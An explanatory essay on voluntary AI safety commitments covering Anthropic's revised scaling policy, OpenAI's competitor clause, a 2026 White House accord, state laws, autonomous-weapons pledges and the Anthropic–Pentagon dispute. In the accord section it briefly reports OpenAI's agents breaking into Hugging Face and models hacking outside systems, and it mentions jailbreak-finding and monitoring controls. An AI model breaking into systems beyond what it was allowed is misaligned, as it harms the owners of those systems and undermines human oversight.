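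Anthropic said it rewrote the policy in February partly because ambiguous tests made it hard to convince others of the danger. It also said that the American government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future models. It cited a report in which RAND judged a security standard meant to stop the world's most capable hacking operations "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels in a way that was easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also blamed "heightened competition".

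Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix of commitments relating to competitors. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a narrower pause remains, but it applies only if the company's own leaders judge that two conditions are both met. Broadly, Anthropic must be leading the field and the risk of catastrophe must be significant. The argument for this limit is that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them.

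The employee who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepts that people could easily have thought the pause was binding, and that this was Anthropic's fault.

One reader commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also call the old pause a commitment. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

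Anthropic was entitled to change its policy, but a promise to pause is useful to others only if they can expect the company to keep it when doing so is expensive. NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA after scientists found good evidence that the modified bacteria were safe, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while its tests were becoming less reassuring.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would not help. It did not claim that the danger had shrunk. The argument is correct if the company that pauses is more careful than its rivals and they would not slow down in response. But every company can believe this about itself, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will pause.

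Anthropic publishes specific safety goals instead of a general promise, and grades its own progress. In February 2026, it set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of bug bounty programs it ran from April to September.

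Anthropic's goal of finding more jailbreaks than outsiders was far more demanding than the chemical industry's codes, because it had a deadline and the comparison could have shown that Anthropic had failed. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and finding more jailbreaks than outsiders does not show how many remain.

Anthropic slowed its work on new models in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei, the CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models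 to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei noted that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would cut Anthropic's lead by about half. So at least one company thought it could slow down alone for a while. But Anthropic chose how long to wait, and rivals cannot rely on a delay that Anthropic's chief executive announces afterwards.

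Other critics thought Anthropic was still moving much too fast. The Future of Life Institute condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported earlier in November that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

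OpenAI made its own policy depend on its competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. It added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI committed to first confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, checking that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeping its safeguards at a more protective level.

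This clause is somewhat reasonable, because restricting OpenAI's model protects fewer people if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

As with the unilateralist's curse, this becomes more likely the more companies there are. OpenAI's conditions should limit how far it goes, and a public announcement would at least let others object, but OpenAI still decides whether it has met the conditions.

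### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of control:

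1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

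Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The accord was about a page long and left the companies to work out how good the controls must be, so they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Stan reports that they later chose dates in January for control standards and board reviews, which fell after the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors. Auditors who start early can help improve the standards, but until the companies agree on some, an auditor may have little to judge a company against except its own rules.

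A good audit is also useless if executives ignore it. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Another internal team might not have changed their minds. The board committee could do more because it can overrule executives, but only if its members understand the warnings and are willing to delay a profitable product.

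David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". Anthropic has since begun working with the outside evaluators that Amodei promised in September. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that other questions remained open. Opponents doubted that a moral obligation was enough. Newsroom America summarises a *Newsweek* commentary that called morality a poor way to regulate frontier AI.

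The accord improves on the chemical industry's original programme because it includes outside audits, which should make breaches easier to discover. But it adds no legal penalty for breaches, and the auditors, unlike the inspectors of nuclear plants, are not backed by a regulator.

### From company policy to state law

The companies intended their 2023 commitments to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. President Biden issued an executive order on AI, but the next administration rescinded it. Congress did not pass a general law on frontier AI, so the states acted first.

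The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe the main requirements:

| Law | Start | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
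| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, from 2028, among other duties |

These laws require companies to publish a framework, which was previously voluntary, but leave them a lot of freedom over its contents. California also requires large developers to follow their frameworks. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so a state can punish a company for breaking its own rules but not simply for weakening them. Anthropic meets the transparency requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a state may find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the company's voluntary policy.

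The penalties are small compared with the profits at stake. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of that revenue threshold. A public finding that a company broke the law could hurt it more than the fine, especially if an injured person then sues. Illinois's audits may matter most in the long run, because they do not rely on companies to report their own failures.

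Members of Congress have proposed going much further. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
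- **SAFE AI Act:** This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Amodei wants a law with many of the same elements, including risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He thinks companies should also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

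None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Amodei also wants federal rules mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz supports him on this despite disagreeing with much of his strategy. In 2025 some politicians tried to block state AI regulation without passing federal rules to replace it. If they had succeeded, American law would still let American companies decide whether to publish a safety framework.

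## Pledges on autonomous weapons and armed robots

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. They are a harder case for voluntary guidelines than gene splicing was. Governments wanted more caution when they asked AI companies for safety commitments in 2023 and 2024, but a government that buys weapons may want less.

NIH could make biologists follow its Guidelines because it paid for their research. A defence ministry also pays for research, but it wants the weapon, so it has little reason to enforce a pledge against building one. It is also unlikely to threaten the industry with a law if the pledge fails, so *dR* in the compliance condition is close to zero. Secrecy also lowers *q*, because outsiders rarely see what a company does under a classified contract.

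A weapon also harms people when it works as intended. Everyone at Asilomar in 1975 agreed that nobody should catch a disease from a laboratory, but argued about how likely that was. Better engineering can reduce a weapon's mistakes, such as an attack on a civilian whom the software takes for a soldier. It doesn't resolve the objection to a machine choosing whom to kill, and more buyers will probably want a more reliable weapon. The 1975 organisers avoided such a dispute by keeping biological weapons off the agenda.

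Restraint is riskier when the rivals are armed forces. A biologist who paused research in 1974 risked losing a discovery to another laboratory, whereas a country that gives up an effective weapon may lose a war. People who favour restraint reply that an arms race would make every country less safe, and the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles include a clause against one. Both sides could be right, because each country might do better by building the weapons whatever the others do, even if all of them would be safer without any.

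### The pledges of 2015, 2018 and 2022

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a "ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". EDGE3 Technologies' *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers* (2015) reproduces the letter's opening, which gives as an example armed quadcopters that hunt for people meeting set criteria. The opening does not count cruise missiles, or drones whose human pilots choose every target, as autonomous weapons. The signatories thought autonomous weapons would be feasible within "years, not decades". By January 2016, 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban.

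The signatories asked governments for a ban but promised nothing about their own work, so a researcher could sign and still take a defence contract. The omission was probably deliberate, since Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the aim was to "help move the UN talks along".

In the Future of Life Institute's 2018 *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, signatories noted that there were no strong laws against such weapons and promised in the meantime to "neither participate in nor support" their development, manufacture, trade or use. The Future of Life Institute (2018) announced the pledge with the backing of more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals, including Google DeepMind, its head Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) quotes their moral reason, that the decision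 to take a life "should never be delegated to a machine".

The word "support" in the 2018 pledge is hard to apply. A company that builds a drone to hunt people has clearly broken the pledge, but one that sells an ordinary image-recognition program to an arms manufacturer may or may not have, and the manufacturer is unlikely to publish how it used the program. Most of the best-known signatories were researchers or companies that did not make weapons, so signing required little change from them at the time.

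In October 2022 six robot makers made a narrower and more testable promise: "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots". Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) lists them as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They also promised not to weaponize the software that makes the robots work, or to help anyone else do so. According to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), the companies had discussed the subject over the previous year.

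These companies worried about buyers as well as armies. SiliconANGLE's *Leading robotics companies say they don't want their technologies to be weaponized* (2022) quotes their fear that "untrustworthy people" could use robots to threaten or harm others. They said they would try to stop customers from arming the robots, but they did not object to the existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement, as *Not Weaponizing Robots* (2022) reports. The letter protected the companies' business as well as the public, because a warehouse or hospital may not want a machine that people associate with guns.

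| Pledge | Who was bound | To what | How others could see a breach | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter | Nobody | Signatories only asked for a ban | There was nothing to breach | Does not apply |
| 2018 pledge | Over 160 organisations and 2,400 people at the launch | No part in, or support for, lethal autonomous weapons | A product, a leaked contract or a report from staff | Largely unknown; no inspector or reporting rule |
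| 2022 letter | Six robot makers | Not to arm general-purpose robots or help others do so | A photograph of an armed robot | Better visible, but nobody inspects the companies |

A photograph of an armed robot doesn't show whether the manufacturer helped to arm it. The agreement also didn't cover companies that hadn't signed it, such as Ghost Robotics, an American company that had let a partner mount a rifle on its robot dog for an army trade show in 2021. By December 2022 Michigan Tech had added a note about a Chinese company's robot dog, which carried a machine gun and could be dropped from a drone.

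### Google's weapons principle

Google had a stricter rule than any of these pledges, and for a time its staff helped enforce it. In 2017 the company joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The software sorted images for human analysts, so it was not an autonomous weapon, but employees feared that it would help the military choose targets. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of them signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned.

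Google had said that the work was "non-offensive". In June it told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year, and a few days later Pichai published the company's AI principles. They set out general aims and listed things Google would not build, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google would still work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

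Unlike outsiders, the employees could see at least some of Google's work for the Pentagon, and they had skills the company needed. They acted as gatekeepers, much as NIH had for biologists, except that they withheld their labour instead of money.

The principle affected at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Google might have lost anyway, so the principle probably cost it less than the contract's value suggests.

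On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. The new principles instead promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

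Several people objected:

- Human Rights Watch said that the change showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law.
- Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that Google would probably now work on technology that can kill people.
- Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained to Wired that Google had consulted neither its employees nor the public.

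Google's reason has some merit as an argument for working with democratic governments, since authoritarian armies may benefit if only companies in democratic countries refuse military work. But it doesn't explain why Google removed the whole list. The company could have allowed more defence work and still ruled out weapons that choose human targets, or surveillance that breaks international norms.

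Hassabis and DeepMind had both signed the 2018 pledge. Removing the principle, which covered all weapons, did not break the pledge, because the pledge covers only lethal autonomous weapons. But it did remove the company rule that had made the pledge easier to believe. The staff were also in a weaker position by then. In 2024 Google had fired about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

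### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Google could drop its principle without anyone's agreement. Anthropic put its limits into its terms with the customer, and the customer wanted them out.

Anthropic was willing to do military work. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, recalls that it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used them for tasks such as intelligence analysis. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using its models for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

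Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* explains that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that powerful AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a person, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. His position was therefore weaker than the 2018 pledge, which has no exception for reliable weapons.

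Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following sequence from the court's opinion:

- **January 2026:** Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
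- **3 March:** Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk".
- **6 March:** The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days at most.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI for either purpose. The two sides still disagreed over who should decide how AI could be used. Common Dreams quotes Parnell as saying that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a part in those decisions and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Amodei also thought the Pentagon's revised wording gave little protection, and in Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026), the company says the wording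 made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use.

The Pentagon had a reasonable concern, because a commander can't depend on software whose maker may object during an operation, and the distinction between broad uses and particular operations can be unclear. But the Pentagon could have addressed it by ending the contract and buying from someone else. The designation went further by also restricting defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work.

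The department relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the judge considered it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk of the kind the law covers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was such a risk. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI company that updates its models. CCIA's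 *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly objects, on behalf of technology companies, that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, though Anthropic says they conflict. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels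 that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Earlier gatekeepers punished people for breaking a guideline. Here the government punished a company for keeping one. If *P* is the cost of such a punishment, the compliance condition becomes

gain + *P* ≤ *qS* + *dR*

In the earlier example of a small field, a member complied because the gain from a breach was 10 and the expected loss was 14. A *P* of 5 raises the gain to 15, so the member breaks the rule. If the government would also welcome the breach, the threat of regulation disappears, and the expected loss falls from 14 to 4.

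Anthropic nevertheless kept its limits, presumably partly because of its values and its reputation among staff and civilian customers. It also had plenty of business outside the Pentagon, and a small company that sold only to the military could hardly have kept such limits. The effect on other suppliers may be larger. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, so at least some people at rival companies agreed that the case mattered beyond Anthropic.

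### The UN talks in 2026

A treaty could take the decision away from individual suppliers. Governments have discussed one for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus.

Most governments want to go further than talks. On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to ask the CCW to start negotiating an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. But an instrument need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding one, according to JURIST's *UN arms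 conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), wanted five years to work on a non-binding text. Russia held that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

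*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the last night. Supporters of a treaty first dropped the requirement that the outcome be a protocol. At about two in the morning, the draft still asked states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and by half past three states would only "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome, but JURIST and the Associated Press report much the same result.

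States now have until 2028 to produce a text and have not yet decided whether it will be legally binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". It is one procedurally, because the members had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but each of them can still veto the result. The biologists of 1975 adopted their statement despite four or five objections, any one of which could have blocked it under the CCW's practice.

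Autonomous weapons are also arriving faster than the rules to govern them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. The 2015 signatories seem to have been right that such weapons were years, not decades, away.

### Do pledges help a treaty or just move the work?

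Supporters argue that pledges make a treaty easier to reach, because engineers who refuse to build a weapon make it less respectable and give diplomats expert support. The 2015 signatories noted that chemists and biologists had backed the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and that most physicists had supported the treaty against blinding lasers (Stop Killer Robots, 2015). The laser ban is an encouraging precedent because governments adopted it in 1995, under the same convention, before armies depended on the weapons. But blinding lasers offered armies relatively little, so giving them up was easier than it would be to give up drones that can fight when an enemy jams their radio link.

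It is hard to tell how much the AI pledges contributed to the 163 votes. Diplomats, the Red Cross and campaigners were pressing for rules at the same time, and people could see drones being used in Ukraine. The pledges evidently did not persuade the United States or Russia.

Critics reply that when one company refuses, another takes the work. Maven continued after Google withdrew, and Palantir, a data company that did not object to such work, became one of its main suppliers. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. Within about a day of Anthropic refusing the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work. OpenAI said it had kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted use for "all lawful purposes". Its published clause on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human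 control.

As with the unilateralist's curse, it takes only one company accepting a job to undermine the others' refusal. If five companies could do the job and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing it, the chance that all five refuse is only about 33 per cent. In practice, one company's decision can influence the others. Employees may demand that their company match a rival's refusal, while a supply-chain designation against a company that refuses may frighten the rest into accepting.

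A refusal can still achieve something when another company takes over the work. The replacement may be slower or less capable, and OpenAI might not have offered any limits if Anthropic had not made them a public issue. Whether this outweighs the loss depends on how good the replacement is and how much the departing company had restrained its customer. If a careless supplier replaces the most careful one, the weapon may end up less safe.

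The two arguments are compatible, since a pledge that fails to stop a weapon can still win votes for a treaty. Løvold thinks that states serious about such a treaty will now have to negotiate it outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, without the United States or Russia. Those treaties led many countries to destroy their stocks, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. They left even though the treaty was legally binding, and so a stronger commitment than any company's pledge.
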